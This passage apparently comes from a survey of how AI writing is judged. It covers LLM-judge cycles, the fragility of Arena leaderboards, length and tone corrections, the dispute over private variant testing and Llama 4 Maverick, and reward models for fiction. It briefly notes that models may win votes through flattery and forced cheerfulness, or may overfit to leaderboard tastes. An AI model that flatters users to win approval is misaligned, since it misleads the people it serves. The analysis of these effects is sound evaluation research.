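Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every reader is consistent. If one reader ranks three models A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three readers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) traces the study of such preferences to Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French mathematician. But Daynauth and colleagues found no statistically significant inconsistency in their Chatbot Arena votes.

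A single LLM judge can also contradict itself on one prompt. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The judges compared replies to general instructions from sets of three models, seeing each pair in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on about 4% of prompts when the models differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5% when all three were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were inconsistent on 21–23% in every case. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance by this measure.

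Much of the inconsistency came from position bias, a tendency to favour a reply because of where it appears. On over 96% of prompts, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three verdicts changed with the order of the replies. But GPT-4-Turbo produced some cycles even on prompts where order made no difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that it applied different criteria to different pairs.

Both of these judges are now old, but newer ones are not always more consistent. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Cycles may be more common when judging stories, since readers can value a story for its plot, style or humour, but neither study included stories.

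Cycles on single prompts mostly disappear when a judge's verdicts are averaged over many prompts. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models this way and found no cycles between models when GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair of answers in both orders. The win rates still did not fit a single scale perfectly. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the competitors, tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. On a single scale, GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. Such mismatches can affect rankings when a leaderboard compares every model with just one opponent. When Xu and colleagues tried each of the 20 models as that opponent, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout.

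### Removing two votes

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes they could remove from an arena to change its top model. They estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the ratings to confirm the result. In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 human votes, removing two was enough to replace one version of GPT-4 with another at the top. On MT-Bench, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes.

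In both of the removed Chatbot Arena votes, the runner-up had lost to a much weaker model. One vote was on a question about Python packages and the other was on a request for programming projects. GPT-5.1 later judged the runner-up's reply clearly better in both cases.

Upsets have a large effect because the fit matches predicted wins to actual wins. If the formula gives a model a 90% chance of beating a weak opponent, deleting a loss to that opponent lowers the model's predicted wins by 0.9 and leaves its actual wins unchanged. Its rating then has to rise until the two totals match again. Deleting a loss to an equal opponent lowers predicted wins by only 0.5.

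Even so, two upsets have little effect on a model with thousands of votes. The rise in its rating is roughly

174 × (predicted wins removed) / (sum of P(1 − P) over the model's votes)

For a model with 2,000 votes and an average P(1 − P) of 0.2, deleting the two upsets removes 1.8 predicted wins and raises its rating by about 0.8 points. Deleting two votes can therefore change the leader only if the top two models are almost tied, because a 0.8-point lead corresponds to a predicted win rate of 50.1% against the runner-up.

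Huang and colleagues tested the effect of the gap between the top two models by removing every vote involving the second-placed model. Changing the leader then required deleting 38 votes, or 63 once they had also removed the models in third to fifth place. They found the same fragility in basketball rankings, where careless voting cannot be the cause. Deleting 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team.

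They attribute MT-Bench's greater stability to its expert annotators and carefully designed questions. But MT-Bench had only six models, so each took part in a large share of the votes, whereas many Chatbot Arena votes involved neither of the top two. Chatbot Arena's 0.003% is therefore hard to compare directly with MT-Bench's 2.74%.

The test also searches for the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking. When Huang and colleagues instead deleted a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes (about 575), the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. With ranks based on confidence intervals, they had to remove 29 carefully chosen votes to change which models shared first place.

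Other close rankings were just as fragile. Removing one vote swapped the models in tenth and eleventh place, and removing another swapped those in twentieth and twenty-first. The models in each pair had nearly equal ratings, so the swaps do not cast doubt on larger differences. By the rough formula above, closing a 100-point gap for a model with 2,000 votes would require deleting about 250 upsets, or one in eight of its votes.

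## Arenas in which people vote

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, has been called Arena since January 2026 (TechCentral, *AI Barometer*, 2026). Its text leaderboard has a creative writing category with more than 1.5 million votes.

### From prompt to leaderboard

In early 2025, LMArena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, or about 2,000 English words, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Users therefore couldn't paste in a long chapter and ask for the next one. After receiving a prompt, the site draws two models. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says the site shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. Some of the models drawn are unreleased and appear under aliases.

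Arena tags each blind vote with the language and category of its prompt. It ranks models in each category by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the votes with that tag, so the creative-writing and coding rankings have the same voters and procedure but different prompts.

Anyone can vote on LMArena, which claims more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries and over 60 million conversations a month (LMArena, 2026). Very few of these conversations end in a vote. By June 2026, three years after it opened, the site had only just passed 10 million votes in total (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). The ratings therefore come from the small minority of visitors who vote, and their tastes may differ from everybody else's.

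The voters' interests also lean towards those of software developers, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The paper cites a count that found dozens of questions mentioning *Star Trek* and none mentioning Chaucer in 33,000 released conversations. The voters have become more international, though, with prompts in languages other than English rising from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

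### How close the leaders are

Arena's creative-writing table of 22 November 2026 lists 425 models and 1,508,322 votes (Arena, 2026). The whole text leaderboard had already passed 7.9 million votes in August, according to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (2026), so creative writing accounts for fewer than one vote in five. The overall figures below come from *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a summary of Arena's rankings a week later by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

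| Model | Creative-writing rating | Overall rating | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1525 | 1502 ± 8 | 8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1521 | 1520 ± 5 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1518 | 1507 ± 6 | 5 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1518 | 1527 ± 10 | 1 |

The model ranked first for creative writing ranks eighth overall, so the overall table is a poor guide for choosing a model to write stories. But the top four models for creative writing are only 7 points apart, so the first should beat the fourth just 51% of the time. The tenth model, with 1490 points, should still win 45% of its votes against the first.

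A 7-point lead is probably smaller than the margin of error. Claude Fable 5.2 had 5,842 votes in the overall table. If a fifth of those were for creative writing, its rating in that category is based on about 1,200 votes. In March, the model leading in creative writing had 1,144 votes, and Arena (2026) gave it an interval of ±18 points and a possible rank anywhere from first to eighth.

### Asking in the middle of a conversation

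Many of Arena's visitors come to test chatbots, and some type puzzles such as how many r's there are in "strawberry". Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes an arena that tries to collect votes from people who are using a chatbot for their own purposes. Scale, which supplies data to AI developers, runs a chat application in which users pick a model and talk to it. The application occasionally offers them a comparison, which they can skip before seeing any replies.

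If users accept, they see one reply from the model they were already using and one from an opponent, with both names hidden. They choose the left reply, the right reply, "both good" or "both bad". The conversation then continues from the winning reply, and the application suggests switching to the model that wrote it. Users have a reason to choose carefully because their choice affects the rest of the conversation. This design could also favour the model whose earlier replies shaped the conversation, so Scale adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula to account for which model was already in use.

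Showdown's voters are also unrepresentative of the public. Their median age is 31, 89% have a college degree, and more than half have an advanced or professional degree. Users with fewer than 20 comparisons supply 95% of the total, so no small group dominates. Scale also admits only verified users, with one account each. Any public vote attracts people who want to promote a particular model, and the experiments with removing votes suggest that a few dishonest votes can reorder models that are almost tied.

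In September 2025, GPT-5 Chat led Scale's Showdown with 1113 points, 19 ahead of Claude Opus 4.1. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 26 points lower with extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it replies, than without it. Scale found that thinking helped on difficult prompts but that most were not difficult. The lower score also reflects Scale's correction for slow replies, one of several adjustments for how a reply is presented.

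### Correcting for length and formatting

Voters tend to prefer long replies. On Showdown, a reply that was 2,000 tokens (word fragments) shorter than its rival won only 20% of the time, and one that was 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. In 2024, Chatbot Arena's users were asking why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, suspected that presentation was part of the answer. They added four measurements of it to the Bradley–Terry formula:

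log-odds that A beats B = (β_A − β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The β's are the models' strengths, in units of about 174 Elo points. The z's are the differences between the two replies in length, headings, bold text and lists, and each γ is the weight that voters give to that difference. For length, the difference is

z₁ = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing the difference in length by the replies' combined length makes it proportional. A gap of 20 tokens becomes 0.02 for replies of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for replies of 40 and 20 tokens. Li and colleagues then rescaled the features so that their weights could be compared.

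The fit estimates the strengths and the weights together. It can separate them because each model's replies vary in length. If a model wins more often when its reply is longer, the fit attributes those extra wins to length and lowers the model's estimated strength.

Length had by far the largest effect. In a later version of the correction, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* gives a weight of 0.238 for length and 0.029 for headings. One extra unit on the rescaled measure is therefore worth about 41 Elo points for length and 5 for headings. An advantage of 41 points is enough to win 56% of votes when the models are otherwise equal.

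When Li and colleagues introduced the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first. Scale's correction on Showdown, which also covers loading time, lowered the rank of two models that tend to write long replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from fifth to eighth.

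These changes do not prove that voters had been fooled. Li and colleagues acknowledge that longer replies may also be better, for example when they include the reasoning behind an answer. Similarly, Showdown's users preferred slower replies. Scale suggests that they took the wait as a sign of careful thought, but some of the slower replies may have been better. *Style Over Substance*, by Wu and Aji, provides more direct evidence of misplaced credit. Raters who were given deliberately flawed answers were more forgiving of factual errors than of answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

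### Whether a story should lose credit for style

Separating style from substance makes sense for factual questions, because good formatting doesn't make a wrong answer right. In fiction, style is a large part of what readers want, so a correction that removed it would remove the quality the leaderboard is supposed to measure.

However, Li and colleagues' four features have little to do with literary style. The correction does not adjust for rhythm, imagery, dialogue or word choice, so a model keeps whatever credit voters give it for those. Stories rarely have headings or lists, and few readers want them there, so the objection applies only to length.

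Suppose two models write equally good sentences, but one writes stories that are a unit longer and gains 41 points from it. Correcting for length is unfair to that model if the extra length makes room for a second character or a better ending, but right if it is padding. Finding out which would take more than the votes. Readers would have to compare longer and shorter versions of the same story in an experiment, and Li and colleagues said they hoped to run randomised trials of this kind.

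Chakrabarty and colleagues' lay readers preferred AI excerpts to human ones even though both had the same word limit, so length cannot be the whole reason ordinary readers like AI prose. Correcting a crowd's votes for length would therefore not make them match expert judgements.

The objection is much stronger against LMArena's later correction for emoji and tone, which grades tone in five steps from very negative to very positive. When LMArena applied it, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. In ordinary chat, the correction may remove the advantage of flattery and forced cheerfulness. But a visitor who types "Make me cry in two sentences" has asked for a particular tone, and the correction would treat the sadness of a good reply as a surface feature. LMArena concedes that tone and quality may be linked, yet it announced that it would extend the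 correction to every category, which is hard to justify for creative writing.

### Testing in private

Developers can also raise a score by choosing which model to show. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by researchers at several universities, a research institute and Cohere, a developer of language models, examined data on 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. In samples of anonymous comparisons from the site, the researchers found 27 unreleased models from Meta in March 2025, shortly before it launched Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Google had 10 on the main site, and academic laboratories had none.

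Arena published scores only for models that became publicly available, so a developer could test many variants and release the one that scored best without revealing the others. The researchers call this selective disclosure and say that only some developers knew it was possible.

LMArena rejects the accusation of favouritism. It points out that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and says that any developer may submit as many variants as the site has room for. It had tested nine for Cohere itself since January 2025. Even if it treats everyone alike, the policy benefits companies with dozens of variants to test. Cohere had a stake in the argument, because it had submitted models and began investigating after one of them seemed to be getting too few votes. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, called the study "quite a salty paper" but agreed that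 picking the best of dozens of variants looked like gaming.

### What the best of N variants gains

Suppose a developer submits N variants that are all equally good. Each one's measured rating is its true rating plus a random error, and the developer publishes the highest. If s is the standard error of a rating, the published score exceeds the true one on average by

expected gain = c_N · s, where c_N = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

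Here φ is the standard normal density, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. The number c_N is the average highest value among N such draws. It grows slowly with N, from 0.56 for two variants to 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

The standard error depends on the number of votes, n. If opponents are evenly matched and a fifth of the votes are ties, each counted as half a win, then in Elo points

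s ≈ 311 / √n

For 1,144 votes this gives 9.2 points and a 95% interval of ±18, the same as the interval Arena published in March. Multiplying s by c_N gives the expected gain in points:

| Votes per variant | 2 variants | 10 variants | 27 variants | 50 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 15 | 20 | 22 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

LMArena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 13 in the table. It also correctly says that the gain disappears as fresh votes arrive. Selection doesn't affect the fresh votes, so if the arena pools them with the n old ones, f fresh votes shrink the gain to n / (n + f) of its original size. A gain of 13 points would shrink to 8 after 2,000 fresh votes and to about 1 after 27,000.

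The gain from choosing the best variant can be larger in a single category, because each category has fewer votes. If only a fifth of a variant's 3,000 votes were for creative writing, the standard error of its creative-writing score would be 12.7 points, and a developer who chose the best of 27 variants by that score would gain about 25 points. In Arena's November table, 27 points separate first place from seventh.

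*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports much larger gains, about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. Both figures come from simulations, and LMArena objects that the result depends on how widely the researchers chose to spread the variants' ratings. By the formula above, a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a spread of about 27 points, several times the sampling error after 3,000 votes.

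The researchers also submitted the same Cohere model to the real site twice, under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, since two identical models with intervals that wide would differ by 12 points on average. But a developer who publishes only the higher score is exploiting this noise.

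Two different versions of a larger Cohere model were rated 38 points apart, about 2.2 standard errors, so part of that gap was probably real. Picking the top-rated variant has a more lasting effect when the variants really differ. Suppose the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and each variant collects 3,000 votes. The winner's measured rating will then be about 41 points above the variants' average. About 38 of those points are a real advantage that would remain if new votes were collected, and the other 3 are luck.

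LMArena regards this as the arena working as intended, because "a good benchmark should help people find the best model." But the advantage is real only in that Arena's voters prefer the variant. Willison suspects that those voters respond to features such as bulleted lists and replies of a particular length, which don't necessarily reflect the underlying model's quality.

### Llama 4 Maverick

The revised abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* says that the developer with 27 private variants later made one model public, which ranked second on the leaderboard. That model was an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and Meta released a different version for general use. *The Leaderboard Illusion* refers to this episode when it warns that the ranked model was not guaranteed to match the publicly available one.

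The released Maverick has done far worse. It came twelfth of 13 models on Showdown in September 2025, and it is 237th of 425 in Arena's creative-writing table of November 2026. Most models near the top of that table are newer, but age explains only part of its position, since it also ranks below a May 2024 version of GPT-4o and below Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller Google model.

LMArena names the experimental Maverick among models "known for strong stylistic and emotional appeal", which is why it dropped under the correction for tone. Voters apparently did like its replies, so more votes would not have corrected its high rating. The rating was misleading because readers could reasonably assume it applied to the version they were about to download.

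### Votes as training data

Developers whose models appear most often also receive the most prompts. In early 2025, the most frequently shown Google and OpenAI models appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, compared with 3.3% for the most frequently shown model from Reka, a small company. Extra votes make a rating more precise but don't raise it on average. However, a developer that runs its model on its own servers can record every prompt the model receives, while a developer whose model runs elsewhere could request only 20% of the data involving it.

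*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of the arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, shared 29.7%. LMArena accused the researchers of undercounting open models, whose share it put at 40.9%. Much of the dispute is about definitions, because the figure of about 9% that LMArena criticized covers only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight models brings the researchers' estimate to 38.6%.

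Old arena prompts are useful for training because some are submitted again. Of the single-turn prompts that Cohere received from the arena in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. To see how much such data might help, the researchers trained three copies of a small model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from arena conversations. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult arena prompts, the copies beat Llama 3.1 8B 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, with GPT-4o as the judge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the two copies trained on arena data did slightly worse than the one trained without it.

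LMArena objects that no person voted in this experiment, so it cannot show how an arena rating would change. The objection is fair, and the reported 112% improvement should not be read as a gain on the leaderboard. The experiment shows that training on one kind of prompt can improve results on that kind without making a model better in general. It is unknown how far this applies to requests for stories, since ArenaHard consists mainly of problems to solve.

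Retiring models also distorts the rankings. The researchers found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, though Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a rating based on old prompts, while the models still in the arena are also rated on new ones. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through, as the mix of tasks shifted, changed the final ranking.

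### What Arena changed

In its reply, LMArena promised to mark retired models and to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants before release. It also promised to label a model's score "provisional" if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, and to remove the label once the released model had collected 2,000 new votes. By the calculation above, the model could still have more than half of the points it gained by luck when the label is removed, if LMArena pools old and new votes. The score would not be labelled if the developer had tested exactly 10 variants, though the developer could expect to gain about 9 points by luck if each variant received 3,000 votes.

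LMArena did not accept the researchers' main recommendation, to publish every variant's score permanently. The researchers had also proposed limiting private variants, for instance to three at a time. According to Mehr News, LMArena now publishes a range of possible ranks beside each model's position, and in 2026 it added a separate measure of factual accuracy to its text leaderboard.

Scale's rules for Showdown are stricter on several of these points. Scale includes only publicly available models on the public leaderboard, keeps each score up for at least 30 days and gives 30 days' notice before removing one. It also promises not to give outsiders the votes behind the rankings, or similar data less than 60 days old. Withholding this data makes it harder for developers to train for the leaderboard and for outsiders to check the rankings.

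### Who pays for the ranking

Arena is now a company that sells evaluations to the laboratories it ranks. It launched its paid service, AI Evaluations, in September 2025, and works with companies including OpenAI, Google and xAI. According to Constantin, annualised revenue reached $100 million in June 2026, although this income depends on how much customers use the service and may not recur. UA.News' *Arena raises $200M at a $3.1B valuation* reports that Arena raised $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January.

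The company has presented itself as neutral. When it raised its first $100 million in May 2025, it promised a "neutral, open, community-driven platform", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Chatbot Arena Raises $100 Million for Platform That Compares AI Models* (2025). When it announced the October round, it argued that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI in real use, according to IT之家's *短短 10 个月几乎翻倍* (2026).

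*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) classes both Arena and Scale AI as private evaluators, organisations that hide some or all of the evaluation process. It warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* accuses Arena of preferential treatment, but acknowledges that the problems may have built up gradually through design choices and concessions to large developers.

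None of these critics claims that a customer has bought a higher rank. The more immediate concern is that a laboratory that pays can learn in detail what Arena's voters like and adjust its next model to suit them, even if Arena counts every vote honestly. LMArena's announcement says that laboratories use its evaluations to improve their models for "user preferences", and the service draws its analysis from the same community that votes on the public leaderboard.

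## Reward models trained to score writing

A reward model needs people only once, to supply the choices it learns from. It can then score text that nobody has read, which makes it practical for ranking thousands of drafts or training another model. An arena, by contrast, can rate a model only after visitors have cast hundreds of votes on its replies.

### From pairs to a number

Developers build a scalar reward model from an ordinary language model, which represents a text internally as a long list of numbers and uses them to predict the next word. They add a layer that combines those numbers into a single score, r. Each training example consists of a prompt, the text that people chose and the text that they rejected. The model scores the two texts separately, and training adjusts its weights to reduce this loss, which Fein and colleagues used for the stories in LitBench:

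loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ, the Bradley–Terry curve in units of reward, converts the gap between the scores into the probability that people would choose as they did. The loss is low when that probability is high.

The invented scores for "Make me cry in two sentences" are 1.3 for the response about the bereaved man and 0.4 for the one about the reunion. Readers chose the bereaved man, so the model's probability for their choice is σ(1.3 − 0.4) = 0.71 and the loss is −ln 0.71 = 0.34. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.29 and the loss 1.24. Equal scores would give a loss of 0.69.

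Training then pushes the chosen text's score up and the rejected text's score down. The strength of the push is the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, which is 0.29 when the scores are in the right order and 0.71 when they are reversed. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore have little further effect.

Reward models are trained with the same maximum-likelihood fit that arenas use. An arena fits one number for each competing model, while a reward model computes its number from the words of the text, so it can score a story that was in none of the training pairs. The loss ignores the size of the difference in upvotes, so a story preferred by 14 upvotes to 10 counts as much as one preferred by 1,000 to 10.

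### Why scores for different prompts are not comparable

The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the model added 5 to every score, the two replies would get 6.3 and 5.4, but the gap would still be 0.9 and the loss would not change. A score of zero therefore has no meaning, and a negative score does not mean that a text is bad. The scale of the scores does matter, because doubling both would widen the gap to 1.8 and raise the predicted probability from 71% to 86%.

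Like Elo-scale ratings, a reward model's scores have no fixed zero, but a reward model's zero can also differ from prompt to prompt. Another LitBench prompt asks for a story of 50 words or fewer with a twist ending. In the winning reply, a singer bowing to applause turns out to be in the shower. Training compares this story only with other replies to the same prompt. Adding 3 to the score of every reply to this prompt, while leaving the scores of the replies about crying unchanged, wouldn't affect the loss on any pair. So if the shower story scores 2.1 and the story about the bereaved man scores 1.3, the shower story isn't necessarily better.

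One network computes all the scores, so it may well give similar prompts similar zero points, but the training data provide no test of this. Differences in zero point don't affect the ranking of stories written for the same prompt. They also don't affect comparisons of two models' average scores on the same set of prompts, because each prompt's zero point cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. The training data don't justify a fixed pass mark for all prompts, such as accepting every story that scores above 2.

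### Verdicts instead of numbers

A generative reward model still produces text, as an ordinary language model does. Fein and colleagues trained two versions. For the simpler one, training raises the probability of the letter for the winning story. They shuffled the order of the stories so that the model could not learn to favour a position. The other version learned to imitate explanations by GPT-4.1, and it writes an explanation before the letter.

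A generative reward model that reads both texts together can compare them directly, and its explanation can change with the request. AC-GenRM, which Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe in *UniCreative*, first writes its own criteria for each prompt. These might be atmosphere and a plot twist for a scary story, or warmth and brevity for a greeting card.

The main drawback of comparing stories in pairs is the number of comparisons required. A scalar model can rank 64 stories by scoring each one once, but 64 stories make 2,016 pairs, or 4,032 comparisons if the judge sees each pair in both orders. The verdicts may also form cycles, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which cannot happen with scalar scores. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) needed a number for each story to train a writing model, so they picked one story from each batch at random as a reference.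 Every other story got +1 if their generative model preferred it to the reference and −1 if not. This method requires fewer comparisons, but it gives the same reward to a story slightly better than the reference and to the best in the batch.

### Learning from upvotes

LitBench tests both designs on stories by Reddit users. Fein and colleagues removed stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, fewer than 50 words or more than 2,048 tokens, and pairs whose upvotes differed by less than 25%. Removing the closest pairs makes the test easier than predicting which story in a random pair got more upvotes. The 43,827 training pairs come from stories posted before 2023 and the 2,480 test pairs from later ones, so no test story appears in the training data.

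The longer story won in 65% of the pairs, so a program that only counted words would have been 65% accurate. To correct for this, the researchers discarded pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. A small reward model trained without this correction reached only 70% accuracy on the balanced test, and it preferred the longer story in most pairs.

The untrained judges' accuracy ranged from 58% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with GPT-4.1 at 70% and DeepSeek-R1 at 71%. Training Llama 3.1 8B as a scalar model raised its accuracy to 78%. The best generative model, built on Qwen, did almost as well. When generative models gave only a letter, those with 1 or 1.5 billion parameters were nearly as accurate as ones several times larger.

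To find out which features earn upvotes, Fein and colleagues extracted 32 that distinguish winning stories from losing ones and fitted a simple model to them. The model picked the winner in 61% of held-out pairs. Detailed introspection by the protagonist, wit and warm family relationships counted in a story's favour, while sustained first-person narration counted against it more than any other feature. Spangher and colleagues found that first-person stories win more votes, but they traced the advantage to popular horror prompts. That advantage should disappear in LitBench, which compares only stories written for the same prompt.

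The study of newly generated stories tested whether the reward model works on machine prose. Crowd-workers preferred the story the model scored highest to the one it scored lowest 56.4% of the time. Between 10 and 13 people judged each of the 40 pairs, for a total of 400 to 520 votes. If all the votes were independent, the margin of error would be about 5 points. Votes on the same pair are not independent, so the true margin is wider and the result may be close to chance. But crowd-workers disagree so often that even a perfect judge might not have matched many more of their individual votes.

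Fein and colleagues regard the study as confirmation that their model generalises to machine-written stories, but another test in their appendix gives a reason for doubt. They ran the model on five sets of pairs from the Writing Quality benchmark, and its accuracy was between 47% and 54% on the four that include machine-written text.

### Learning from professional edits

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) introduced that benchmark along with WQRM, a reward model trained on professional writers' edits. The edits come from LAMP, a collection of 1,282 machine-written paragraphs of 150 to 400 words that professionals revised to remove clichés, overwriting and needless explanation. LAMP also includes a quality score from 1 to 10 for each paragraph before and after editing.

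Chakrabarty and colleagues used 1,000 of these paragraphs for training, in two ways. WQRM learned to identify the better of two paragraphs, on the assumption that the edited version was better. It also learned to predict each paragraph's score, with a loss equal to the squared error:

loss = (predicted score − expert's score)²

Adding 5 to every prediction would greatly increase this loss, so WQRM's scores are on a fixed scale. Its scores for different prompts are comparable to the extent that the experts graded consistently.

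The benchmark combines 4,729 judgements from five sets. The table gives the percentage accuracy of WQRM, the LitBench model and two OpenAI models used as untrained judges.

| Set | Pairs | Texts compared | Labels | WQRM | LitBench model | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | 1,120 | Human and AI | Experts | 99.8 | 50.2 | 67.7 | 7.5 |
| Art or Artifice | 144 | Human and AI, or both AI | Experts | 80.6 | 47.2 | 85.4 | 56.2 |
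| LAMP test set | 1,206 | AI drafts and edited versions | Experts | 72.6 | 47.8 | 41.4 | 37.8 |
| Style Mimic | 300 | Both human | Experts | 67.3 | 66.8 | 67.5 | 47.7 |
| LM Arena | 1,959 | Both AI | Crowd | 51.0 | 53.8 | 59.6 | 55.4 |
| Average of the five | | | | 74.3 | 53.1 | 64.3 | 40.9 |

WQRM has the highest average, but much of its lead comes from one test set, Synthetic Mirror. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text and doesn't measure quality, scored 100% on that set, so the human text must have been the labelled winner in every pair. GPT-4o did poorly on it because it chose the AI text in more than nine pairs out of ten. Without Synthetic Mirror, WQRM averages 68% and o3 63%.

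The average also gives the 144-pair Art or Artifice set the same weight as the 1,959-pair arena set. Counting every pair equally would lower WQRM's score from 74% to about 70%. On the arena pairs, WQRM did no better than chance. A model trained on professional edits evidently learns little about what arena visitors like, which is consistent with the disagreement between experts and lay readers.

To check WQRM on new text, Chakrabarty and colleagues had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B write 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. Versions of the same models trained to edit then produced 20 revisions of each draft. For each draft, three writers from a group of nine professionals ranked the original, the revision with the highest WQRM score and a random revision chosen from those that scored at least as high as the original. The highest-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58, the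 random revision 2.09 and the original 2.26.

WQRM's preferences matched the experts' in 66% of comparisons, and in 72.2% when its scores differed by more than one point. An individual expert was more likely to prefer the higher-scoring text when the gap was larger, doing so 55% of the time when it was half a point or less and 80% of the time when it exceeded 3 points. These results are stronger evidence than LitBench's study of new stories, although the test was close to WQRM's training data because the revisions came from models trained on the same kind of edits.

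A later experiment with WQRM is less convincing. The researchers retrained it with 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 published paragraphs by MFA students, each scored 7.5. The new version gave award-winning authors a median of 8.9. It gave language models between 4.8 and 6.6 when their prompts contained little detail. Chakrabarty and colleagues infer that all the language models write poorly without good content to work from. But they had scored the human paragraphs based on who wrote them, so the model could have learned to reward signs of human authorship.

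### Removing errors and matching length

A reward model may score well on an ordinary test by detecting mistakes. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that advantage in *Beyond Correctness*. Their test, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts from 51 kinds of writing, including poems, scripts, eulogies and product reviews. Twenty language models wrote the texts. An automatic filter removed about 15% of them for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt, and eleven trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality.

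The researchers kept a pair only if its scores differed by at least one point, at least two of three annotators agreed on the winner, and the two texts did not differ greatly in length. Disagreement between readers is therefore a weak explanation for low accuracy on this test. None of the 21 judges had been trained on it.

According to the abstract, scalar reward models averaged 52.7%, LLM judges averaged 53.9% and generative reward models achieved 81.8%. The first two figures cover four scalar models and fourteen judges, respectively, in both languages, while the third is one model's result in English.

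| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

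The three generative models average 64.6% over the two languages, 12 points above the scalar models, but one of the three accounts for most of that lead. In English, RM-Mistral matched the larger DeepSeek-based model and beat the smaller one.

Ying and colleagues conclude that judging subjective quality may require a model to reason before it decides. But all three generative models come from the RM-R1 series and reason first, and two of the same size differ by 25 points in English, so the best model's starting point or training must explain much of its success. General-purpose reasoning models did not do well, with o3 scoring 48.1% in English and Claude 4 Opus 61.0%. The best LLM judge, at 68.7%, was Doubao 1.5 Pro from ByteDance, whose researchers helped build the test.

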